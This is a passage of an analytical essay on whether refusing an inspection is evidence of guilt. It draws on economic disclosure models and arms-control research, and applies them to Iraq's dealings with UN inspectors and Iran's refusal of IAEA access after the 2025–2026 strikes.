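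Another route to full disclosure seems less practical. A company that can't afford to verify its value may publicly spend an amount equal to that value, so that investors can infer the value from the spending. The company thereby gives up everything it gains in reputation, and Bertomeu and colleagues themselves doubt that managers would settle on something so expensive.

Their model also has multiple equilibria. In one example, with a fixed cost of 3 and companies drawn from two overlapping groups, investors can value a silent company at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and each value is correct in its own equilibrium. In the middle equilibrium, higher costs perversely lead to more disclosure. The same happens in the unstable solution of the two-type example, where raising C from 0.8 to 0.9 reduces the share of compliant parties that refuse from about 10% to 4%.

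Bertomeu and colleagues choose among equilibria by imagining that a silent company can propose a more favorable interpretation of its silence. Investors have reason to accept the interpretation if it describes exactly the companies that would gain from it. This test always selects the equilibrium with the least disclosure, which is the mild reading in the two-type example with C at 0.8. In effect, a refuser would argue, correctly, that many compliant parties would refuse if observers stopped presuming guilt.

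Compliant parties have good reason to propose the mild reading, since they lose 0.23 on average under it and 0.40 under the harsh one. Violators would gain even more from the change. Observers may not accept it, though, because they would give up a rule that identifies every violator for one that leaves 20 violators hidden among 52 innocent refusers. A government that fears a hidden weapon has reason to keep the harsh reading, but investors who only want to pay a fair price have no particular reason to.

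### What companies' forecasts suggest

Bertomeu and colleagues estimated their model on companies' forecasts of their own annual earnings. Investors eventually learn the actual earnings whether or not a company made a forecast, so researchers can see what the silent companies earned. Inspectors rarely learn what a refused inspection would have found. The sample has 19,060 observations, each covering one company in one year. They measured earnings relative to analysts' expectations, in standard deviations of actual earnings per share.

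Companies often published bad news, so the model has to let disclosure costs vary. If the cost were fixed, there would be a sharp cut-off, and no company would forecast results below it. The estimated average cost is 1.77 units, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.48 to 2.06. The standard deviation of the costs is 4.04, about six times that of the managers' own expectations. Differences in disclosure costs therefore affected the decision to forecast far more than differences in the news.

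Silence was correspondingly weak evidence. According to the fitted curve, about 70% of companies whose earnings came in one unit below expectations had made no forecast, compared with 62% of those one unit above. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, which would raise a 20% suspicion of bad news to 22%. The ratio understates how strongly silence indicated what managers knew, since earnings also depend on later events, but not by much. In the model, investors mark a silent company down by only 0.11 units.

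The estimates imply that about a third of the costs are negative, meaning that those companies gain from disclosing apart from any effect on their share price. Smith mentions possible reasons, including a reputation for candour and the fear of lawsuits over withheld bad news. The model can't separate these from one another or from the need to protect a trade secret. The ratio of 1.1 shouldn't be applied to inspections, because a company that skips a forecast doesn't face an accuser with a specific allegation. The ratio is so low because silence mostly reflects the costs of disclosure when those costs vary widely and outsiders can't see them, and that may well be true of inspections too.

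### When secrets and guilt go together

A party that refuses an inspection can say it is protecting a secret, but a violator can say the same thing just as easily, so the statement alone doesn't change the inference. Proof of the secret's value would help, but it may reveal much of the secret. Bertomeu and colleagues build this problem into their model by assuming that a company can't disclose its cost separately.

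When observers know that a party has valuable secrets, they can safely excuse its refusal only if having secrets is unrelated to guilt. Suppose that 50 of the 100 parties have secrets so valuable that they would never allow an inspection, and the other 50 have none. Violators refuse as before. How strongly a refusal suggests guilt then depends on how many of the 20 violators have secrets.

| Violators with valuable secrets | All refusers | Chance that any refuser is a violator | Chance if it is known to have valuable secrets | Chance if it is known to have none |
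|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 20 | 66 | 30% | 8% | 100% |
| 10 of 20 | 60 | 33% | 20% | 100% |
| 16 of 20 | 54 | 37% | 32% | 100% |

Parties with valuable secrets all refuse, guilty or not, so observers learn nothing more about them from the refusal itself. The right estimate depends on whether such parties were more likely to be violators in the first place. If forbidden work tends to take place in the same buildings as legitimate secret work, the bottom row may be the realistic one. An observer who accepted the secret as a complete excuse and went back to 20% would be too trusting in that case, but too suspicious in the top row.

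We can't tell from refusal rates which row applies. The 54 refusals in the bottom row could also occur if secrets and guilt were unrelated and slightly fewer parties had secrets. Bertomeu and colleagues face the same difficulty with their forecasts. Their estimates assume that a company's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, the data rule out a correlation below about −0.15 but fit a wide range of others, each with its own estimate of the costs. If the correlation is strongly positive, even knowing its value can leave two possible sets of costs.

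Silence can also be a sign of good news. Smith describes models in which a company's good news would attract competitors into its market, so disclosure costs most when the news is best. In some equilibria of these models, companies disclose only moderate news, and those with the worst or the best news stay silent.

In *Voluntary Disclosure and Risk Sharing*, Suijs (2001) models two firms that compete for an investor's money. Each knows its own return but not whether the investor will think it high or low for the industry. The firms always disclose everything if the investor can commit in advance to assuming the worst about a firm that stays silent, but they may not otherwise. There may also be an equilibrium in which silence indicates a high return, because firms reveal low returns and withhold high ones. They withhold high returns because a firm that already expects investment sees little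 to gain from risking a bad reaction.

Bertomeu and colleagues note that separating the cost of disclosure from the news being withheld would typically require an outside change that affects only one of them. For an inspection, the natural candidate is a less intrusive offer. If the inspectors agree to see fewer secrets but can still detect violations as well as before, compliant parties lose much of their reason to refuse, while violators keep theirs.

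## What do states risk by letting inspectors into military sites?

The most serious risk for a government may be that an inspection helps an enemy win a war. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden missiles also sees how well the base is defended. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) model this problem to explain why states spend so much on weapons when agreed limits would leave both sides better off. They argue that the inspections needed to make the limits credible often make the inspected state too easy to attack.

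### A floor and a ceiling

The model has two states, one that might arm and one that might monitor it. They bargain over repeated rounds about something they both want, such as territory. In each round, the monitoring state either proposes how to divide it or takes a costly action, which might be an invasion, air strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own. If it makes an offer, the other state chooses whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. After accepting, it may start a secret weapons effort. The effort has a modest chance of succeeding in each round, and both states know immediately if it does. Until then, the monitoring state may detect it, and openness makes detection more likely. But openness also improves the monitoring state's prospects in a conflict and worsens the other state's.

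In an arms control deal, one state agrees not to arm and the other rewards it with better offers. For the deal to hold, secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

On the right, G is what a cheat gains by getting the weapon instead of being caught and punished, λ is the chance that a round of effort succeeds, and k is the cost of the effort. On the left, S is the joint gain from the deal, which is the most a cheat can lose, and τ is the chance that monitors catch an effort that has not yet succeeded. The discount factor δ is a little below 1 because the gains and losses come a round later. The inequality sets a minimum for τ, below which the monitoring state can't rely on the deal and has no reason to make it.

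Inspectors may also learn so much that a deal becomes impossible. Suppose the whole dispute is worth 10, and the inspected state could get 5 by throwing the inspectors out and arming. If the inspections have revealed enough to make an attack worth 6 to the monitoring state, the two states need a total of 11 to prefer the deal, but they have only 10 to share. If the inspectors had learned less, so that an attack was worth only 4, an even split would satisfy both.

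A deal that depends on inspections therefore needs a level of monitoring above the floor and below the ceiling. If deterring a cheat takes a 60% chance of detection, but a chance above 40% makes the inspected state too tempting a target, no such level exists. Coe and Vaynman show that without the ceiling there would always be a deal, even if a cheat could quickly build a decisive weapon, because the inspected state could admit as many inspectors as deterrence required. This is the arms control version of unraveling, and both fail because openness can harm the party that discloses.

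When no deal is possible, the inspected state arms and stays closed, because openness would weaken it in a conflict. Coe and Vaynman point out in the appendix to their article that it can't be staying closed to hide the arming, since the other state already expects it to arm. A state can also stay closed while complying with a deal, if satellites and spies are good enough to catch it cheating without its help.

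The model can't supply a likelihood ratio by itself. Each state knows what the other stands to lose and what tempts it, so there are no innocent and guilty types for an observer to tell apart. The model does explain why disclosure can harm a state, and why that harm can change even if the secret stays the same. A floor plan is harmless to share with a friendly government but dangerous to share with one that is planning an air strike.

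### Battleships and missile factories

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman argue that this was because warships were easier to monitor. A battleship took years to build and was usually in plain view, so spies and newspapers could count them, and the naval treaties needed no inspections. Factories could switch from airliners to bombers, and conscription could enlarge an army quickly, so limits on those forces would have required inspectors. Such inspections were feasible, since the Allies had supervised Germany closely under the Treaty of Versailles and even the French admitted that it worked.

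France wanted inspections in any wider agreement, and Britain resisted them. British government papers show why. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only as long as other countries didn't know. Ministers feared that if France learned of the shortages, it would stop believing Britain's promise under the Locarno treaty to help defend it against Germany. Anyone who took Britain's resistance as a sign of guilt would have wrongly suspected a hidden arsenal.

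The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but succeeded in the SALT I talks that followed. Coe and Vaynman credit satellites, which by then let each side count the other's missiles. Changes in how the missiles were launched may also have helped. In the early 1960s, military missiles and space rockets used much the same boosters and launch pads, but by the end of the decade the missiles were moving into silos, which were easy to distinguish from space launch sites.

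The negotiations over intermediate-range missiles are the closest thing to a test of what happens when inspectors offer to see less. These missiles had mobile launchers and could evade satellites by moving at night, so a ban needed inspections. In the first round of talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections "anytime anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, believing that the Americans would use them to study its other weapons. American officials eventually decided that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth technology and radar.

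In the second round, the Americans proposed inspecting a single production plant, with a sensor to show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others. Both sides accepted that this would miss some violations, and the arrangement led to the treaty of 1987. It also helped that Soviet leaders had concluded that their generals opposed inspections largely to conceal waste and incompetence. Even a party that has broken no agreement may want to avoid embarrassment as well as protect secrets.

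Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from private papers, where officials had less reason to invent excuses than in public. This evidence is less useful to an observer at the time, who hears only the public excuse. Coe and Vaynman chose their cases for variety, and report that the arms races in them account for about 40% of world military spending over two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, but not how much of the money safer inspections would have saved.

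### What else the inspectors see

Technology affects both how much access inspectors need and how much a state can safely allow. If a weapon closely resembles something civilian, inspectors need more access to tell the two apart. If the armed forces and the economy use the same technology everywhere, each look reveals more that has nothing to do with the treaty, so the state can safely allow less access.

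Space technology came to have both problems. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. When the superpowers discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s, Soviet negotiators kept asking to include the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to prove it. By 1984 the Reagan administration was telling Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections close enough to help would reveal too much about other military and civilian systems. By then satellites guided American forces, and both superpowers' forces relied on them for intelligence. Several rounds of talks failed to produce a ban.

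Nuclear technology has only the first problem. The same plant can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, and satellites can't show what is going on inside it. Nuclear plants usually stand apart from other military activity, so a visit to one reveals little about a country's army or air force. When West Germany negotiated over inspections in 1967, its officials worried about industrial espionage but raised no wider military danger. In peacetime, then, a state has a weaker excuse for turning inspectors away from a civilian enrichment plant than from a missile base.

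Coe and Vaynman note that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, because access to those bases might have helped the United States choose targets. Ten years later, the nuclear plants were attacked.

### Iran since June 2025

Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian version of the IAEA's restricted report of 13 November 2026, gives the sequence of events. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and decided at the end of June to withdraw its inspectors for their safety. Iran's president then signed a law suspending cooperation on 2 July. In September, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for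 resuming inspections. Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the Board passed a resolution demanding information and access. American and Israeli forces attacked again from 28 February 2026.

In September 2026 the Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for non-compliance, the first such referral in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. Two months later the agency reported that it was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion" of declared nuclear material. It acknowledged that the attacks had created an "unprecedented situation", but blamed Iran's lack of cooperation for the gap in the agency's knowledge.

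That gap includes the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium. Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) notes that this figure is an estimate for 13 June 2025. The bombing began then, so the figure doesn't show how much Iran has now. By the agency's yardstick, that is enough for ten bombs if Iran enriches it further, according to Radio Farda's *تصویب قطعنامهٔ آژانس؛ «ایران درباره ذخایر اورانیوم و تأسیسات هسته‌ایش گزارش دهد»*.

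Iran argues that inspections would help its attackers. Tehran claims they are meant to find out how much damage the bombs did, Radio Farda reports. In a letter of 3 November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that repeated American threats against its nuclear sites had removed the conditions for normal inspections. Its envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, told the Board that blaming Iran for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

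The United States, Britain, France and Germany replied at the same meeting, on 19 November. They accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the view of the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, that no technical obstacle keeps inspectors out (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Grossi had also told Iran in October that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement under any circumstances.

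Neither reply addresses Iran's main argument. Even if inspectors are able to enter a bombed plant, they may learn things there that would help somebody bomb it again. Grossi's legal point concerns whether Iran is in breach, not whether it has diverted uranium. He partly conceded the practical point when he told the Security Council that the agency was ready to consider Iran's legitimate concerns about safety and security.

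Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could ease the problem by reporting only whether the state is complying. This works only if the state trusts the inspector to keep everything else from its enemies. That trust may be hard to earn, since American intelligence reportedly penetrated the UN inspection teams in Iraq. Iran also has more recent reasons for doubt. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the US State Department has offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, and Iran complained that this could tempt inspectors to spy. Grossi promised efforts to protect confidential information, but news agencies quoted his restricted November report the day it went out.

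A sensor like the one at the Soviet missile plant wouldn't solve this, because the uranium's location is both what the agency most needs to check and what a bomber most needs to know. The same goes for a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Iran declared it on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due the next day, when the bombing began. *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency has never inspected the plant and still can't confirm its location. Diplomats suspect it is in a network of tunnels.

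### What the bombing does to the inference

Here, a violator is an Iran that has diverted uranium towards a weapon, and a compliant party is an Iran that hasn't, even if it has committed other breaches. We can model peacetime with the version of the running example in which compliant parties' costs of openness run from 0 to 0.5 and only violators refuse. We can then add the same danger of attack, measured on the same scale, to every party's cost.

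| Danger added to openness | Compliant parties' costs | Chance that a refuser is a violator |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 20% or 100%, depending on what observers believe |
| 0.8 | 0.8 to 1.3 | 20% |

Violators face the added danger too, but they would refuse anyway, so it changes only what compliant parties do. At an added danger of 0.8, every compliant party also refuses, so observers learn nothing from a refusal, even though refusals identified every violator in peacetime. The same is true of any added danger above 0.5.

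Nobody can measure where Iran falls in this table, but its leaders can hardly consider the danger small. Israel attacked while the agency was still inspecting Iranian sites almost daily. The first strikes of the 2026 war killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. Keeping inspectors out hasn't protected Iran either, since the second war came after eight months without access to the bombed sites. If Iran expects more bombing whatever it does, the only risk of openness is the extra damage that the inspectors' information would make possible. The attackers already know where the main plants are, so the information that matters is mostly about the uranium and whatever survived.

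I would put Iran nearer the bottom row of the table than the top, which makes its refusal weak evidence of diversion. An observer who thought diversion 20% likely before the refusal should still think it about 20% likely afterwards, which is frightening when there is enough uranium for ten bombs. Diversion is also easier without inspectors. When they came almost every day, Iran could hardly have moved the stockpile without their noticing. Now it could, so suspicion may reasonably grow with time even if the refusal itself proves little.

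### Which refusals would tell us more

Iran's conduct before the bombing is better evidence than its conduct since. In June 2025 the Board condemned failures to cooperate that went back to 2019, when Iran could not yet cite the bombing of its nuclear plants. But those failures concern past undeclared work and are only indirect evidence of where the enriched uranium is today.

Refusals at sites that nobody has bombed would also reveal more. Iran has let inspectors into the undamaged Bushehr power station, which shows that it doesn't reject all inspections. But an Iran that had diverted uranium would have let them in too, since it would have had no reason to keep the material there. The agency repeatedly gave notice of inspections at the Tehran Research Reactor and the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories, but got into neither. If the strikes spared both, Iran can't say that inspectors would be assessing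 bomb damage there, and a compliant Iran would have less reason to refuse. It would still have some reason, because the American threats aren't limited to sites already hit.

Iran's deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said in November 2026 that inspectors would not see the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met. If the fighting ended with guarantees that Iran had reason to trust, a continued refusal would be much stronger evidence that it had diverted nuclear material. Iran's conditions complicate the inference, because a government may withhold access to win concessions whether or not it has diverted anything.

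Some evidence doesn't depend on Iran's permission. Satellite images from early 2026 showed regular traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. Iran could have been moving the material or guarding it. Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran repairing or rebuilding its damaged plants. In June he had described a "widespread impression" that the stockpile was still near Isfahan, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. Both remarks count somewhat against diversion, but a bomb programme could use a small hidden plant instead of the damaged ones, and a widespread impression doesn't confirm where the stockpile is.

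The most useful demand would be one that a state can easily meet if it still has its uranium and can't meet if it has used it. A June 2026 memorandum between Donald Trump and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, came close to this. It envisaged that Iran would dilute its enriched uranium on site, under the agency's supervision, as part of a final agreement. Iran would have to present the material for dilution, which would leave much less there worth bombing. Trump declared the memorandum dead three weeks later. If Iran refused such an offer while well protected against attack, that would be far stronger evidence than its refusal to open a tunnel in wartime. If Iran accepted but presented only 300 kg, the agency would still have to work out whether the rest had gone into a weapons programme or was still under the rubble.

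## Why might a compliant party be unable or unwilling to prove it?

If Iran presented only 300 kg of uranium because the other 140 kg was under the rubble, it would be innocent of diversion but unable to prove it. Neither more access nor a guarantee against attack would help much. Most of the parties discussed so far could prove their compliance, but doing so would reveal a secret or help an enemy. Other compliant parties have no proof, would be worse off if everyone believed them, or expect the same punishment whatever they prove.

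### Missing proof

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing what the company earns. Disclosure would reveal no trade secret, so unraveling should lead managers to release their forecasts. One explanation is that investors don't know whether a manager has a forecast. A manager who withholds a bad forecast can then look like one who has none, much as a seller who hides a bad test result can look like one whose test was inconclusive. Jung and Kwon (1988) extended this model.

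In the running example, suppose that 20 of the 80 compliant parties have lost their records and that disclosure is free. The other 60 prove their compliance. That leaves 20 violators and 20 compliant parties without proof, so a silent party has a 50% chance of being a violator, and the likelihood ratio is 4.

A heavier penalty for refusal may persuade a party to disclose a secret, but a party without records stays silent whatever the penalty. Raising the penalty therefore hurts that party without making silence any more informative.

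Missing proof also gives cover to parties that do have proof but don't like what it shows. Suppose that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a share p of parties can't prove theirs. Parties with proof disclose if their quality is above a threshold T, which has to equal the average quality of everyone who stays silent:

T = [p × ½ + (1 − p)T × T/2] / [p + (1 − p)T], so T = √p / (1 + √p)

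The share of all parties that stay silent is then exactly √p, where p is the share that lack proof. If 1% lack proof, 10% stay silent, and nine in ten of the silent could have shown proof. If 25% lack proof, half stay silent. A fairly rare excuse can therefore hide a lot of bad news, which is a reason for inspectors to require good records from the start. A party that can't produce them has then broken at least the record-keeping rule.

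### When doubt is useful

A country that proves it has no weapons also proves this to anyone thinking of attacking it. Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model this problem in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*. A small country decides whether to invest in advanced weapons, and the investment may fail. Only the small country knows whether it has the weapons. It then decides whether to admit inspectors, who never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. Finally, a big power decides whether to attack.

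In the model, the big power may be a dove that prefers peace, a hawk that prefers war, or an opportunist that wants to attack only if the small country is unarmed. The small country can't tell which it faces, and the big power can't rule out that the small country's leader is "crazy", meaning more dangerous with weapons, perhaps because he would share them with terrorists.

Suppose an opportunistic big power would gain 2 by attacking an unarmed country and lose 8 by attacking an armed one. It won't attack if it thinks the chance of weapons is above 20%. An unarmed country refuses inspectors because they would reveal that it has no weapons, which would invite an attack. An armed country could try to deter an attack by showing its weapons, but it also refuses, because the big power could take the display as a sign of a crazy leader and attack for that reason. In this equilibrium nobody admits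 inspectors, so a refusal reveals nothing, and unraveling fails even though proof is perfect and nearly free.

The model has another equilibrium in which only armed countries let inspectors in, to scare off opportunists. A refusal then shows that the country is unarmed, the reverse of Rice's inference. This equilibrium is no safer, because an unarmed country can't count on others' doubt for protection, so every small country tries to get weapons.

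Doubt can therefore reduce the spread of weapons by giving an unarmed country some of the protection that weapons would. If weapons are expensive enough, every type of big power prefers doubt to full disclosure. Hawks and doves have little use for the inspectors' findings, and both would rather the small country stayed unarmed. When weapons are cheaper, some opportunists prefer full disclosure. The small country doesn't always benefit from doubt, because an opportunist may attack an armed country that it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons.

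Baliga and Sjöström also let the big power speak first. In the resulting equilibrium, only opportunists demand inspections, because only they would act on the results. An unarmed country that receives the demand knows it faces an attack whether it accepts or refuses. It refuses, if only to avoid the small burden of the inspection. The demand also encourages the country to arm.

In the model, doubt about whether a small country is armed can deter its enemies because some small countries do arm. If doubt protected them all as well as weapons do, none would have a reason to buy weapons, and their enemies should realise this and stop being afraid. *Nuclear Proliferation, Inspections, and Ambiguity* (Benson and Wen, 2012) examines how often doubt works when the stronger state can also offer money for disarmament. It compares a game in which the stronger state can't see whether the other has armed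 with one in which inspections let it see.

Doubt prevented an attack and left both states better off only under narrow conditions. The stronger state could not be too worried about the other's weapons. The most ambitious kind of weaker state had to value the weapons in war at more than they cost, and value owning them even more. Benson and Wen suggest India before its 1998 nuclear test as a possible example. Under most other conditions, inspections were more likely to bring peace and keep countries unarmed. Deterrence by doubt is therefore unlikely to explain a typical refusal, although a leader may wrongly think it will work.

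A party may also face several audiences that want different things. *Silence is Safest* (Bond and Zeng, 2018) considers a company that doesn't know whether investors want risky or steady cash flows. Suppose riskiness runs from 0 to 10, and one kind of investor pays that number for the company's securities while the other kind pays 10 minus that number. A company that reveals a 9 gets either 9 or 1. If it stays silent, and investors think it could be at either extreme, it gets about 5 from either kind. A company with a 5 gets 5 from either kind even if it discloses, so disclosure carries no risk. If companies dislike risk, then in the paper's equilibrium those at both extremes stay silent and those in the middle disclose.

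*Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* applies a similar idea to a country with two enemies, one inclined to attack if it is weak and the other inclined to strike first if it is becoming strong. Whether the country can gain by keeping both unsure of its strength depends on how hawkish they are and how good their intelligence is. Iraq seems to have been in this position, between Iran and the United States.

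A party may also keep good news quiet because mentioning it looks anxious. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2005) imagine university instructors whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, with everyone above one third holding a PhD. Students form their own rough impressions of each instructor. If nobody mentions a PhD, the best instructor can expect a rating of about 0.67 and the weakest PhD holder about 0.44. The weakest has the most to gain by mentioning it, so students who hear about a PhD assume they have met the weakest holder and give a rating of 0.33. Because this is lower than any PhD holder can expect by staying silent, none of them mentions it. In California's public universities, economics professors were less likely to use their titles in voicemail greetings and syllabuses if their department had a doctoral programme.

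A well-regarded company may not bother to get a voluntary certificate showing that it meets a minimum standard. This kind of modesty probably matters less when an accuser has demanded an inspection, and it is a poor explanation for keeping inspectors out of a suspected weapons plant.

### Punishment either way

A threat to punish refusal gives a compliant party a reason to accept inspection only if accepting it makes punishment less likely. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, calls the implied promise not to punish a party that complies "coercive assurance". He argues that governments neglect it. By his count, American national security strategies since 1987 contain on average thirteen times as many threats as such assurances.

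His argument can be put in a simple formula. Suppose that a punishment does harm M, that it follows a refusal with probability r and follows full cooperation with probability s, and that openness has other costs, d. A compliant party opens up if

(r − s) × M > d

With M at 10, r at 0.9 and s at 0.3, the threat outweighs any harm from openness smaller than 6. If the accuser doubles the punishment but raises s to 0.7 by doing so, the threat outweighs only harm smaller than 4. If s reaches 0.9, the threat has no effect, however large the punishment.

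Steps that make a threat more believable tend to make the promise of restraint less believable, a trade-off Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. Massing an army on the border shows that a government is serious, but it also makes an invasion look likely whatever the other side does. Governments also recruit allies and rouse public opinion to strengthen their threats, and may then be unable to call off the punishment when they want to.

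Sincere accusers can also punish a party that complied. They may attach the same sanctions to several demands, so that meeting one doesn't lift them. In 2023 Iran released five American detainees in return for access to $6 billion of its own oil revenue. Hamas, which Iran supports, then attacked Israel, and Washington pressed Qatar to freeze the money again before Iran had used any.

An admission can also lead to punishment by revealing something the accuser didn't know. Pauly suggests that accusers reduce the fear of punishment by sharing their evidence first, since a suspect loses less by admitting what the other side can already prove. But a party that learns exactly what the accuser knows also learns what it can safely leave out.

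### Iraq and the inspectors, 1991–2003

George W. Bush later recalled a version of the unraveling argument. If Saddam Hussein didn't have the weapons, "why on earth would he subject himself to a war" he would almost certainly lose? Pauly tries to answer this in the book's chapter on Iraq, *Sanctions with Inspectors*, using recordings of Saddam's meetings and CIA studies written after the invasion.

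In April 1991, after the Gulf War, the UN Security Council told Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Sanctions would continue until it did. The IAEA handled the nuclear programme, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, checked the other weapons.

According to Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge research, Saddam first ordered the centrifuge work to resume. He soon changed his mind, let inspectors in, and secretly had the weapons destroyed. His son-in-law Hussein Kamil persuaded him to declare only what the inspectors already knew about. The Iraqis expected the inspections to be short, and feared that declaring more would give the United States an excuse to attack.

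At this stage, obstruction did show that Iraq was breaking the terms. In September 1991 Iraqis tried to stop inspectors from leaving a site with documents about Iraq's nuclear weapons programme. At a centrifuge laboratory, Obeidi's staff had to strip the building to its frame, remove the topsoil and build a copy with no detectable traces of enriched uranium.

But in hiding its old programmes, Iraq also destroyed the proof that it had ended them. Pauly cites a CIA study which found that Iraq got rid of most of its undeclared items together with the records that could have confirmed their destruction. In other cases, Iraq kept the proof but couldn't use it safely. Officials hid papers showing what had happened to the propellant for Iraq's Scud missiles because the papers would also have revealed another violation, that Iraq had made its own oxidizer.

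In November 1993 Iraq accepted long-term monitoring, hoping that sanctions would end at once, but they continued. In July 1995 it admitted to a biological weapons programme but denied having put the agents into weapons. Kamil fled to Jordan the next month and told inspectors that Iraq had weaponized them. Iraq then led inspectors to boxes of documents on Kamil's chicken farm and accused him of hiding them.

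The CIA later judged that this was a genuine, if face-saving, attempt to come clean, and that major concealment ended that year. At the time, it made Western analysts more suspicious. They saw how much Iraq had managed to hide and concluded that it admitted things only when caught. Iraq's behavior over the previous four years made that a natural conclusion, but it was out of date by then.

UNSCOM responded by investigating how Iraq had concealed its programmes, and asked to visit more military sites and Saddam's palaces. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Shortly before Iraq stopped cooperating in August 1998, he assured them in private, "We have nothing; not even one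 screw." The inspectors left in December, just before American and British air strikes.

Inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under the threat of invasion. Hans Blix, who led them, remembered an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence and people to interview. The effort still did not produce a full account of the old programmes. In February 2003 an Iraqi official told Blix that war was coming whatever either of them did.

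Saddam had grounds for thinking so. Bush had said publicly in April 2002 that he had decided Saddam had to go. That July, according to the diplomat Richard Haass, Rice cut short his questions about Iraq because the president had already decided. Steve Coll, who wrote a history of the period, calls the diplomacy "a test designed for Saddam to fail".

Rice wrote in January 2003 that a disarming country would lead inspectors to its weapons. Iraq couldn't do this because it had destroyed its weapons more than ten years earlier. The Iraq Survey Group, whose findings Duelfer presented to the Senate, also concluded that Saddam hoped to resume weapons work once sanctions ended.

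### Which explanation fits Iraq?

The best-known explanation for Iraq's behaviour is that Saddam wanted Iran and his other enemies to think he still had weapons of mass destruction. According to a 2006 study by Woods, Lacey and Williamson, cited by Baliga and Sjöström, he told his inner circle that Iraq had none, then rejected a suggestion to remove all doubt because it might encourage an attack. Benson and Wen note that the phrase for this strategy, "deterrence by doubt", comes from a commander of Iraq's Republican Guard. After his capture, Saddam told FBI interrogators that he had worried more about showing Iran his weakness than about how Washington would react if he kept inspectors out.

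That testimony is substantial, but much of what Iraq did doesn't fit it well. A government trying to look armed would probably not have handed over boxes of documents in 1995 or searched for evidence of its innocence in 2002. Pauly finds no new support for the theory in his sources, and Saddam, as a captive, had reason to present his mistakes as strategy. Fear of Iran may have made him more willing to keep inspectors out between 1998 and 2002, but the advice to admit only what the UN already knew explains the concealment of the early 1990s much better.

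Saddam also had reason to fear for his own safety. The inspectors wanted access to parts of his personal security apparatus, and a list of former weapons sites could also serve as a list of targets. Pauly finds this explanation most persuasive from 1998 onwards, when regime change was Washington's open policy. It is an unusually severe case of the harm from disclosure that Coe and Vaynman describe.

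Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's "cheater's dilemma" adds a problem inside the Iraqi government. As Pauly summarises it, officials feared that new disclosures would anger Saddam even when he had authorised them, so a fragmented bureaucracy struggled to comply. A dictator's order to be honest may therefore not be carried out. Pauly accepts this but thinks it puts too much blame on Iraqi mismanagement, because the outside powers failed to recognise openness when they got it. The two accounts are compatible, and in both, past cheating makes honesty dangerous.

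Of the three mechanisms in this section, the expectation of punishment has the strongest support. It appears in Saddam's private conversations as early as August 1991, when he complained that he had given up his weapons and received nothing in return. It also explains why Iraq became more open after Kamil's defection, when it had less left to reveal and so less to lose by revealing it. The evidence has weaknesses, because Saddam may have been performing for his advisers and the CIA was partly explaining its own mistake. Pauly also concedes that his theory doesn't explain why Iraq readmitted inspectors in 2002, when it had little reason to expect mercy. One possible answer, based on the formula above, is that even a small chance of avoiding an invasion may be worth taking.

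Missing proof matters more for judging Iraq in 2003. Iraq had created that problem itself in 1991, but by 2003 it could not have fully solved it even if it had wanted to. It would have failed to account for its old weapons whether it had hidden them or had destroyed them without keeping records. Its incomplete answers were therefore much weaker evidence than Rice supposed. The inspectors' findings were more informative, and the inspectors were mainly occupied with dismantling missiles that could fly about 30 km beyond the permitted range.

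## How does the option to refuse change the decision to cheat?

In the running example so far, 20 of every 100 parties cheat, whatever the inspectors do. But a party's decision to cheat depends on how likely an inspection is and what consequences it would face for turning the inspectors away.

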